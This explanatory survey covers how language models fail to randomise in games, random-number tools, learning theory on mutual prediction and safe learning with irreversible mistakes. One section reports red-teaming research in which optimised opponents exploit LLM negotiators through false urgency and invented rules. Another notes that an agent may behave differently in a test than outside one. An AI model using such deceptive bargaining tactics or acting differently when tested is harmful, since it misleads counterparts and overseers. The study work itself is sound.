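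When the models could reason before answering, all six favoured their own larger prize, as people do. As Row at k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. As Column, they should have chosen Left 12.5% of the time. Gemma (15%) and Haiku (17%) came close, but Gemini never chose Left. Nemotron chose it 47% of the time, mostly because it picked whichever action was listed first.

A model can choose actions at the equilibrium frequencies and still be predictable. At k = 2, all six models playing as Row chose Top about half the time, as equilibrium requires. This happened because Foster listed Top first in half of the questions and the models almost always picked the first action listed. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who saw the list could predict its every choice, even though its totals looked like those of a fair coin.

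Some of the resemblance to people may come from the training data, because Gemini sometimes recognised the experiment. When it played as Row at k = 4 with a $100 base prize, Goeree or Holt appeared in the summaries of its reasoning for 42% of its replies.

### Working out the mix, then picking one action

The models' mistakes do not come from ignorance of the theory. Foster read 68 replies in full, including a total of 48 from Gemma, Qwen, and Haiku (as Column). In all 48, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, though Haiku made a few errors, and then gave a reason for choosing a single action.

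In equilibrium both actions are equally good, so the models chose between them on other grounds. As Column, Haiku and Gemma chose Right in some replies, citing its larger equilibrium probability, and Left in others because it gives the two players more in total. As Row, Qwen usually treated Left and Right as equally likely, which at k = 8 makes Top worth (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and Bottom 1.5. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

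Each of these answers may be defensible on its own, but a model that always breaks the tie the same way plays a pure strategy.

Gemini's answers in the two roles also contradict each other. As Row, it usually predicts that Column will go Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicts that Row will play Top, so it goes Right. If two copies of Gemini met at k = 8, the one playing Row would earn about 1 on average instead of 1.875.

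### Following stated odds

The models also failed to follow odds stated in their instructions. After reasoning, a model told to choose a letter with probability 3/4 chose it almost every time. When the odds were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely letter, and Luna and Nemotron chose the other one in at most about 1% of replies. Gemma often described an imaginary draw, such as a die roll, but still chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies with unequal odds. People tend to make the opposite mistake, matching the odds even in tasks where always choosing the more likely option would give better results.

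Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem either, because in the game it pushed choices towards an even split whatever the right odds were.

Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row while seeing their earlier ones. With even odds, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. Playing for a dollar a round, a Matcher who always guessed a switch would win an average of 60 to 98 cents a round against these five. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. Gemma and Qwen seemed to be filling a quota, much as the footballers had.

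Foster cites several other studies with similar results. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) found that models asked to sample from a stated distribution return its most likely value. Alonso Silva (2025) found that models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but did not play it. *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that models lock into a nearly pure strategy in matching pennies.

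### What a random-number tool fixes

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model told to choose K with probability 1/4 can choose it whenever the number is below 0.25. In the task with stated odds, the models used the tool for nearly every decision, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Most of the remaining error was no more than chance would produce.

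In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the tool and what odds to apply. To measure how predictable they still were, Foster found the opponent's most profitable action against half of the replies to each question, then calculated what it would have earned against the other half. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k. For comparison, a Column player who knows that Row always plays Top earns 2 instead of 1.5, a gain of 33%.

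| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Decisions at k = 8 that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| **Qwen3.8** | 21.5% | 3.9% | 56% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.9% | 6.6% | 38% |
| **Gemma 4** | 24.1% | 11.1% | 2% |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 56.2% | 13.7% | 93% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but hardly ever when the prize for Top was larger. Nemotron used it often but with the wrong odds. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. Foster therefore suggests that users who know the right odds should give them to the model along with the tool.

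### Opponents that simulate or search

Foster calculated these gains from recorded replies, and no real opponent was trying to profit from them. Other researchers have built opponents that do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had language models haggle repeatedly over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer. Models that merely saw the record of earlier rounds mostly failed to improve. The new negotiator instead builds a rough copy of its counterpart:

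1. It thinks of several strategies and writes a possible message for each, usually five in all.
2. A second model studies the earlier rounds and imitates the counterpart.
3. The negotiator plays out the rest of the negotiation against this imitation, once for each message.
4. It sends the message that earned the most in simulation.

This raised the earnings of Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as both buyers and sellers, although Qwen3 gained several times as much as Claude. Simply letting a model think for longer sometimes made it do worse. Liu and colleagues show that the harm from a flawed imitation grows only in proportion to its errors, so a rough imitation can still be useful.

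The counterpart does not always lose. In a second game, where two players swap goods they value differently, their combined gains were highest when both used the method.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, optimised an opponent against one fixed target at a time. In their bargaining game, two players split 100 points and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. Either player can walk away with 0. A search program repeatedly rewrites the opponent's instructions, plays each version against the target and keeps the most profitable ones. The average results in points were:

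| Target | Opponent's profit before search | Opponent's profit after search | Target's profit after search | Target's profit with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| **GLM-4.6** | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

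All six targets lost points on average even though they could have walked away without loss, so the opponents exploited them in the strict sense. The figures for GPT-5.2 imply that about a third of its negotiations ended without a deal and that it lost about 20 points in each of the others.

The opponents mostly relied on false urgency and invented rules. One told its target that a player's profit was the total minus that player's share, which made a share of 25 out of 100 look like a profit of 75. Consistently refusing bad deals would have been a better defence than choosing at random, as it would be for the shopkeeper who always pays.

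Wang and colleagues then had each target summarise its worst episodes as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. The last column shows the resulting profits, but these were against the same opponent as before. Preliminary tests suggest that the rules usually work against newly optimised opponents too, though some targets need further rounds of attack and repair.

### The weakness in Go programs

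Weaknesses in Go programs can be hard to repair permanently. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human, by having it practise against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Its best-known method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The method also worked against other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

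Retraining KataGo against the trick did not remove the weakness. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo, like a chess program, plays extremely well but imperfectly, so an opponent with a copy to practise on can search for the rare positions it misjudges.

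### Copies that choose alike

Finding a weakness takes effort, which is more worthwhile when many copies of a model share the weakness. Suppose finding a flaw costs an opponent $10,000 and exploiting it yields $1 per deal. The opponent would lose $9,000 against an agent that makes 1,000 deals, but gain $990,000 against a model whose copies make a million.

Foster found that when two copies of the same model answered the same question as Row at k = 8, with reasoning but no tool, they chose the same action 90% to 99% of the time. In equilibrium, they would agree half the time. With the tool, agreement fell to about half for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

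Identical agents can also interfere with each other when nobody is trying to exploit them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied groups of nine agents that each had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. Every agent received the same evidence that A, which had been down, was working again. If all nine chose A, only six jobs succeeded and B went unused. An agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, compared with a 6 in 9 chance at A, so the agents had a selfish reason to spread out.

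Agents that choose independently with the same odds complete the most jobs, 7.4 on average, when each chooses A about 74% of the time. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent its own random number without explaining what it was for. The average rose to 7.4 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Sol's agents used the number to break the tie. In one test, they never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Luna and Haiku still sent almost every job to A. Haiku needed an explicit rule, which sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A. With this rule, both Haiku and Sol averaged about 7.5 jobs.

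The numbers helped only if they were private. When all nine of Sol's agents saw the same number, whole groups moved together and completed 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number. When the agents saw different numbers, they completed 7.25 jobs, even though the overall share of jobs sent to A was almost the same.

### Predicting choices in new conditions

In all these experiments, agents are observed repeatedly in much the same situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that an observer can fail to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, even if the agent always makes the best choice according to its own beliefs. In a medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Observers have seen the results of both, and the AI's beliefs match those results. Of the patients so far, 40% had blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 helped all of these patients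 and treatment 0 helped half of them. The AI now has to treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

The AI's choice depends on how it thinks the other 60% of patients would have responded at that level, and observers cannot infer this from its past behaviour. Treatment 1 could work for anywhere from 40% of the new patients, if it would have helped none of that 60%, to 100%, if it would have helped all of them. The same range for treatment 0 is 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, observers cannot rule out either choice.

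The paper proves that for changes of this kind, observers can rule out an action if and only if its best case is worse than some other action's worst case. For example, if 80% of the earlier patients had been at the new level, treatment 1 would work for at least 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 60%, so observers could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, observers can be sure only if more than two thirds of the earlier patients were at that level.

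Watching the AI in several different settings can narrow the ranges. But if observers and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice. The same is true if the AI has learned a goal of its own and observers do not know how that goal relates to the intended one.

These limits apply to people who can see only the agent's past behavior. Someone with a copy of the agent can run it in the new conditions and see what it chooses, provided it behaves the same way in a test as it does outside one.

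## Can agents that reason about each other both predict correctly?

In the Adversarial Offer, the seller predicts what the buyer will do, while the buyer knows only how accurate those predictions are. But a buyer could also try to predict the seller. If each side predicts the other and then chooses its best response, each prediction has to account for the other, and it is not obvious that both can be right.

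*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave an early, encouraging result for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. It updates these probabilities after every round and always plays a best response to them. A strategy specifies how to act after every possible history of play, so it can include learning.

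Kalai and Lehrer prove that if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", both players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately and play at least approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs contain a grain of truth when they give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy.

### Why a grain is enough

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies follows a rule that involves no chance, and a player starts out giving that rule a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each round, the player gives some probability to the side of the coin that the opponent then shows. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the player's starting beliefs gave to the whole sequence. It can never fall below 1 in 1,000, because the true rule alone contributes that much. Each round in which the player gave the side shown a probability of 50% or less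 at least halves the product. Ten such rounds would bring it down to 1 in 1,024 or lower, so there can be at most nine, however long the game lasts.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Kalai and Lehrer in which both players meet the condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round, or forever, and will defect for good once anyone has defected. The best response to any such beliefs is another strategy of the same kind. If both players give every such strategy some probability, they will end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, and each will predict the other correctly.

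A player cannot guarantee a grain of truth by considering every possible strategy. There are uncountably many, so any probability distribution over them must give some of them zero probability, and the opponent may be using one of those.

### How matching pennies breaks the condition

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) explains an objection by the economist John Nachbar using a game of matching pennies in which each player believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If the Mismatcher has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds, a Matcher who began by considering every bias equally likely now expects heads with probability 7/12, or 58%, and so shows heads with certainty. The Mismatcher reasons in the same way and also chooses one side with certainty. Each player expects a random toss, but the other's action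 is already determined. Neither player is using a fixed bias, so neither set of beliefs contains a grain of truth, and playing more rounds does not help.

Although the players' forecasts of each other fail, their overall frequencies can still approach equilibrium. Foster and Young note that when players respond to each other's past frequencies in this game, those frequencies approach the equilibrium of one half each. An observer who knew both players' rules could even work out every coin in advance.

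Nachbar proved in 1997 that a cleverer choice of hypotheses does not solve the problem. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no set of strategies can meet all four of these conditions in games like matching pennies:

- Each player learns to predict an opponent who uses a strategy from the set.
- The set includes simple variations on its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set includes a definite one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
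- The set always includes a nearly best response for each player.

The conflict is easiest to see when the Matcher's best response is a deterministic rule. Swapping heads and tails in that rule produces an opponent who shows the opposite side from the Matcher in every round. By the second condition, this opponent belongs to the set, so the Matcher should learn to predict it. But if the Matcher predicts heads, it shows heads and the opponent shows tails, so the prediction is wrong.

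If the Matcher had given this opponent even a 1 in 1,000 chance, it could have been wrong at most nine times. It is wrong in every round, so it must have given the opponent no chance at all. Likewise, any player who never randomises and always shows the side of the coin its forecast favours must give no chance to an opponent that perfectly simulates it, so its beliefs about that opponent lack a grain of truth.

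Nachbar's theorem covers repeated games that meet two conditions. No action is always at least as good as the others, and the most a player can guarantee with a single definite action is less than the lowest average payoff the opponent can hold it to when the player knows the opponent's odds. In matching pennies, heads and tails each guarantee only −1, but a player who knows the opponent's odds can average at least 0. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is always better in a single round.

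### When exact ties never happen

If both players randomised, each could correctly predict the odds of the other's actions, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies. But a player who maximises its payoff exactly will randomise only when two actions are equal in value. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that such ties are too rare for this to work when players do not know each other's payoffs.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies for ice cream cones, milkshakes, cokes and bags of chips. How much each player likes each prize is drawn at random from a continuous range before the first round, and only that player knows the result. If the players care only about the current round, the argument for round 11 goes as follows:

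1. B's forecast depends only on its starting beliefs and the first ten rounds. There are about a million possible histories of that length, so B has a limited number of possible forecasts.
2. Each forecast makes B indifferent only if B's tastes satisfy one exact equation. If B expects heads with probability 12.7%, for example, B's average enjoyment from showing heads at those odds must exactly equal its average enjoyment from showing tails.
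3. Tastes drawn from a continuous range satisfy such an equation with probability zero. B therefore shows a definite coin, and by the same argument so does A.
4. Whatever two coins they show, one player loses and would have switched if it had predicted correctly. At least one forecast must be badly wrong.

Foster and Young extend the result to players who care about the future, whatever their starting beliefs and however they learn. With probability one, at least one player's average squared prediction error never shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that players see all past actions, have independent private tastes that never change, and always choose exactly the best action.

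In Harsanyi's purification, each player's forecast is right on average across all the private bonuses the other might have. Foster and Young's players' forecasts can be right in this sense too, but these players face the same opponent in every round, and such a forecast stays wrong about nearly every individual opponent.

The assumption of exact maximisation matters most for real agents. Suppose two people play matching pennies for a dollar, and private tastes change each payoff by up to one cent. If both toss fair coins, each does at most a cent a round worse than they would with their better action. Players who do not mind losing a cent can both randomise and predict the other's odds correctly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are almost rational in this way. They test their hypotheses about each other against recent actions and replace any that fail.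 This solution is not available to agents that break near-ties by habit instead of randomising, as the language models did when they picked whichever action came first.

### Oracles that randomise

In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a theoretical way around these results, called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A typical question is whether a program is more than 50% likely to output heads. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above 50% and no if it is below. If it is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random.

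A program could ask the oracle whether the program's chance of outputting heads is above 50%, then do the opposite, outputting tails after a yes and heads after a no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output tails and the answer would be false. Always saying no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the chance of heads is exactly 50%, which is the only case in which the oracle may randomise.

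In matching pennies, each player can ask the oracle whether heads or tails has the higher expected payoff and play that side. If the oracle gave either player a definite answer, the other would make a choice that made that answer wrong. The oracle's answers are consistent only if they make heads and tails equally good for both players. It then answers at random, so both players randomise without having chosen to.

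Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable strategies. They prove that it also contains a best response to beliefs spread over the whole set. Players who hold such beliefs and know the game they are repeating therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds approach an even split between heads and tails.

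A second theorem covers players who do not know the game, or even that they have opponents. They use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, follows the strategy that would be best if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Over time, the probability that each player is playing a nearly best response approaches 100%.

The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating its third condition, since some strategies in the set randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy in the set can replace. It avoids Foster and Young's theorem because payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle affects the players' beliefs enough to make them exactly indifferent between two actions.

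No real agent could use the construction as it stands. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, but there may be no way to tell when it has settled. The theorems also don't limit how long the players can take to converge. Most importantly, all the players have to consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

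### Agents that also predict themselves

A player that can predict others like itself should also be able to learn something about them from its own choices. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a theory around this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about universes that include the agents themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. An agent's choice can then be evidence of what similar agents will do, and the agent takes that evidence into account when choosing, as evidential decision theory recommends.

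Some agents treat their own choice as evidence about what their twin will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins where mutual cooperation pays $1 million and defecting adds $1,000, such an agent cooperates if doing so makes it think its twin is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to cooperate. Two agents that predict each other perfectly can therefore either cooperate or defect, depending on how they reason about their similarity.

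Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This is weaker than an equilibrium based on the true similarities, because an agent may be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

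The grain of truth comes from giving the agents beliefs that cover all computable universes and favour simple ones, again using reflective oracles. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with unrelated agents, so these beliefs give it more weight from the start. The result is a standard for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and gives little indication of how quickly a real one would learn.

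### Sampling one hypothesis at a time

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models a language model as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, with the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis, and then playing the best response to that strategy. Language models do not calculate exact best responses to all their beliefs.

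With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using a single draw is at most the probability that two independent draws differ. An agent that gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10% therefore loses at most 0.18, and one that is 99% sure loses at most about 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the loss disappears, and Kang proves that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The proof assumes that each agent considers a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy, and that play eventually reveals that strategy or one that is equivalent for the agent's purposes. The first assumption is the grain of truth condition again, which is demanding when both agents learn because each set must then include the other agent's way of learning. The theorem also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where mutual prediction is hardest.

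Kang tested the idea by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about price promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and each condition had 20 runs. The copies chose an action directly, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or sampled a strategy for the opponent and planned ahead. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games:

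| | Choose directly | Predict the next move | Sample a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown** | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| **Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

Predicting only the next move was enough to reach some equilibrium, but not to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments. In the cooperative tests, the prompt described the target strategies and encouraged each copy to expect the other to follow them. The results show that planning helps agents carry out an equilibrium they have been told about, but they don't show that agents can find one unaided.

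### Learning to read a co-player

Agents can also learn to infer each other's strategies without a menu to choose from. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly generated strategies that responded only to the previous round. The networks weren't told who their opponents were, so they had to work this out during the game.

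Networks trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods. They ended up defecting if they were told what kind of opponent they faced or were trained only against other learners.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in three steps. First, they trained a network against only the simple strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent within a game and switch to the best response. Next, they froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the gains. For example, an extortionist might cooperate 60% of the time after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. The other player does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 a round, while the extortionist earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Finally,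 they trained two extortionists against each other, and the two pushed each other towards full cooperation.

The last step was not always stable, as some pairs of extortionists trained with one method later returned to mutual defection. The experiment also used a single game and very small networks, so it is only weak evidence about larger models, although those also adapt to their opponents within a conversation.

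### How long a predictor keeps its advantage

If an opponent follows a definite rule and a player starts with a grain of truth about it, meaning the player gives that rule some positive probability, the opponent can surprise the player only a limited number of times. The limit grows slowly as that starting probability shrinks, from nine bad forecasts at 1 in 1,000 to 19 at 1 in a million. The surprises can come at any time, so an opponent could behave predictably for years and save them for the rounds with the highest stakes.

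If a player never randomises, a predictor that can simulate it may keep its advantage forever, as in Armstrong's game, because the player cannot include that predictor among the possibilities it considers. The advantage ends only if the player finds a source of private randomness or stops playing.

When both sides learn, one may not stay ahead of the other for long. Foster and Young show that in almost every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong, but it need not be the same player's each time. With many learners, beliefs can keep shifting even if the game never changes. *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024) simulates agents who repeatedly choose between two actions and learn from past rewards. Each agent's choice helps some of the others and harms the rest. If these effects are one-sided enough, the only stable outcome is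 for everyone to choose at random, but the agents do not settle on it and keep forming strong beliefs that shift chaotically.

A player who learns to predict perfectly may remain at a disadvantage, as the program does in the number game. The extortionist's partner knows the exact odds it faces but earns only 0.2 a round.

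## When a mistake cannot be undone

A learner that uses Hedge can safely try every action because each mistake loses at most one point and the next round offers the same choice again. Other mistakes change everything that follows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

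Researchers usually model such cases with a set of states. In each round, the agent's action affects both its reward and its next state. The rules for moving between states are called transitions.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. One leads to heaven, where it earns 1 point a round forever, and the other leads to hell, where it earns nothing forever. It can never come back, and nothing distinguishes the doors. Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, works through the same example as two possible worlds. The agent's total reward after T rounds is:

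| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left door** | 0 | T |
| **Right door** | T | 0 |

An agent that goes left has a regret of T in World 1, and one that goes right has a regret of T in World 2. Only the first choice matters, and the agent has to make it before it has any evidence, so its probability p of going left is the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is pT in World 1 and (1 − p)T in World 2. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Every policy therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

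An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin limits its expected regret over T rounds to T/2 in both worlds, but it still has an even chance of ending up in hell. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is 5,000.

Some measures of regret miss this problem. If regret measures only whether the agent could have done better in the situations it met, an agent in hell has no regret after the first round, because every action there gives zero reward. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and a reference policy separately from the same starting state, so the agent's regret includes every round it spends in hell while the reference policy is in heaven. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar comparison to formally define a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time.

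### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One solution is to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike compares an agent that has made the worst possible choices so far, and now switches to the best policy, with one that has followed the best policy from the start. An environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects shrinks to zero over time. Suppose a wrong turn takes 10 rounds to undo. An agent that looks 100 rounds ahead loses 10% of its prospects, while one that looks 1,000 rounds ahead loses only 1%, so the same mistake matters less as the agent's planning horizon grows.

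Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent's regret grows more slowly than time if its expected prospects approach the best possible and its planning horizon also grows more slowly than time. Thompson sampling meets the first condition if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The theorem doesn't apply when a mistake, such as a crash, can't be undone.

Another solution is to reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. This suits a Go program, which can lose a game and start another. But Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for general environments with resets eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. If an agent picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the ten is always fatal, its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. Training in a simulator avoids real deaths only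 if the simulator includes everything that could kill the agent.

An agent can also start out knowing what is safe. Plaut and colleagues cite work in which the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and other work in which it knows one completely safe policy and also gets resets. Someone has to supply this knowledge, and a safe option may score poorly. If the agent at the two doors can stay outside for 0.3 points a round, always doing so guarantees that it avoids hell but gives it a regret of 0.7T in both worlds.

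### Asking for help

People often know which actions are dangerous without being able to write down a complete list. Kosoy's approach uses this knowledge by giving the agent an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and then sees what it did. The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. It can otherwise be a poor guide. In an environment without traps, an advisor that acts at random would qualify.

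The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose. It drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. Since the advisor sometimes makes the best choice, the agent eventually learns that the best actions are safe, and it can do much better than the advisor.

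If the agent's planning horizon is T rounds, Kosoy's bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the bound on the number of delegations as T^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million rounds, these powers are 1 million and 100, so the agent would lose about 1% of its reward and delegate about 100 times. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, each bound is more than 1,000 times larger, so the guarantee is useful only for a far longer horizon. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, and a real agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

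Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and give the agent no hypotheses about the environment. In any round, the agent may ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state, and it hears the answer before acting. It can't ask about other states, and it never sees its rewards.

The agent has to apply the mentor's answers to new states, so Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as good in a similar state. They represent states as points in a space. The extra danger from reusing an answer is at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant. The agent then proceeds as follows:

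1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for an earlier state, within a distance ε of the present one, where it asked for help and the mentor chose the proposed action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it as a precedent.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

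Suppose L is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. A wrong action with a precedent then adds at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe, and twenty such mistakes add at most 2 points. Choosing a smaller ε for longer runs shrinks the total added risk towards zero, even though the agent acts more often.

If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient and its average reward approaches the mentor's. But the agent has to collect precedents throughout the space, which takes much longer when n is large. Leaving out constants, the bound on questions works out as follows:

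| Numbers describing a state | Questions in 1 million rounds | Rounds needed before questions fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| **3** | 178,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| **10** | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and recognising unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. They expect data collected beforehand to reduce the number of questions. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, since an agent that follows a mentor who would make an irreversible mistake has no regret by this measure.

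### When an opponent controls the surroundings

Part of this guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each state after seeing everything the agent has done. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's added risk of catastrophe, compared with a mentor facing the same states, approaches zero as runs get longer. This requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn with a limited number of mistakes. The guarantee offers little protection if the adversary can create situations that even the mentor would not survive.

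Most research on agents that face adversarial surroundings without a mentor relies on resets. The agent plays a series of episodes of equal length, each beginning in the same state. If an opponent chooses the rewards but the transitions stay fixed, regret over K episodes need only grow as √K. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) build on this result by studying what happens when the opponent can also change the transitions.

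In the worst case, the agent's problem is like guessing a password. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives an example in which the agent does slightly better on average if it plays one secret sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. The agent stays in a "good" state as long as it makes no mistakes, but it cannot recognise that state because the opponent randomly relabels the states at every step. It can only test whole sequences, and the result of each test is noisy.

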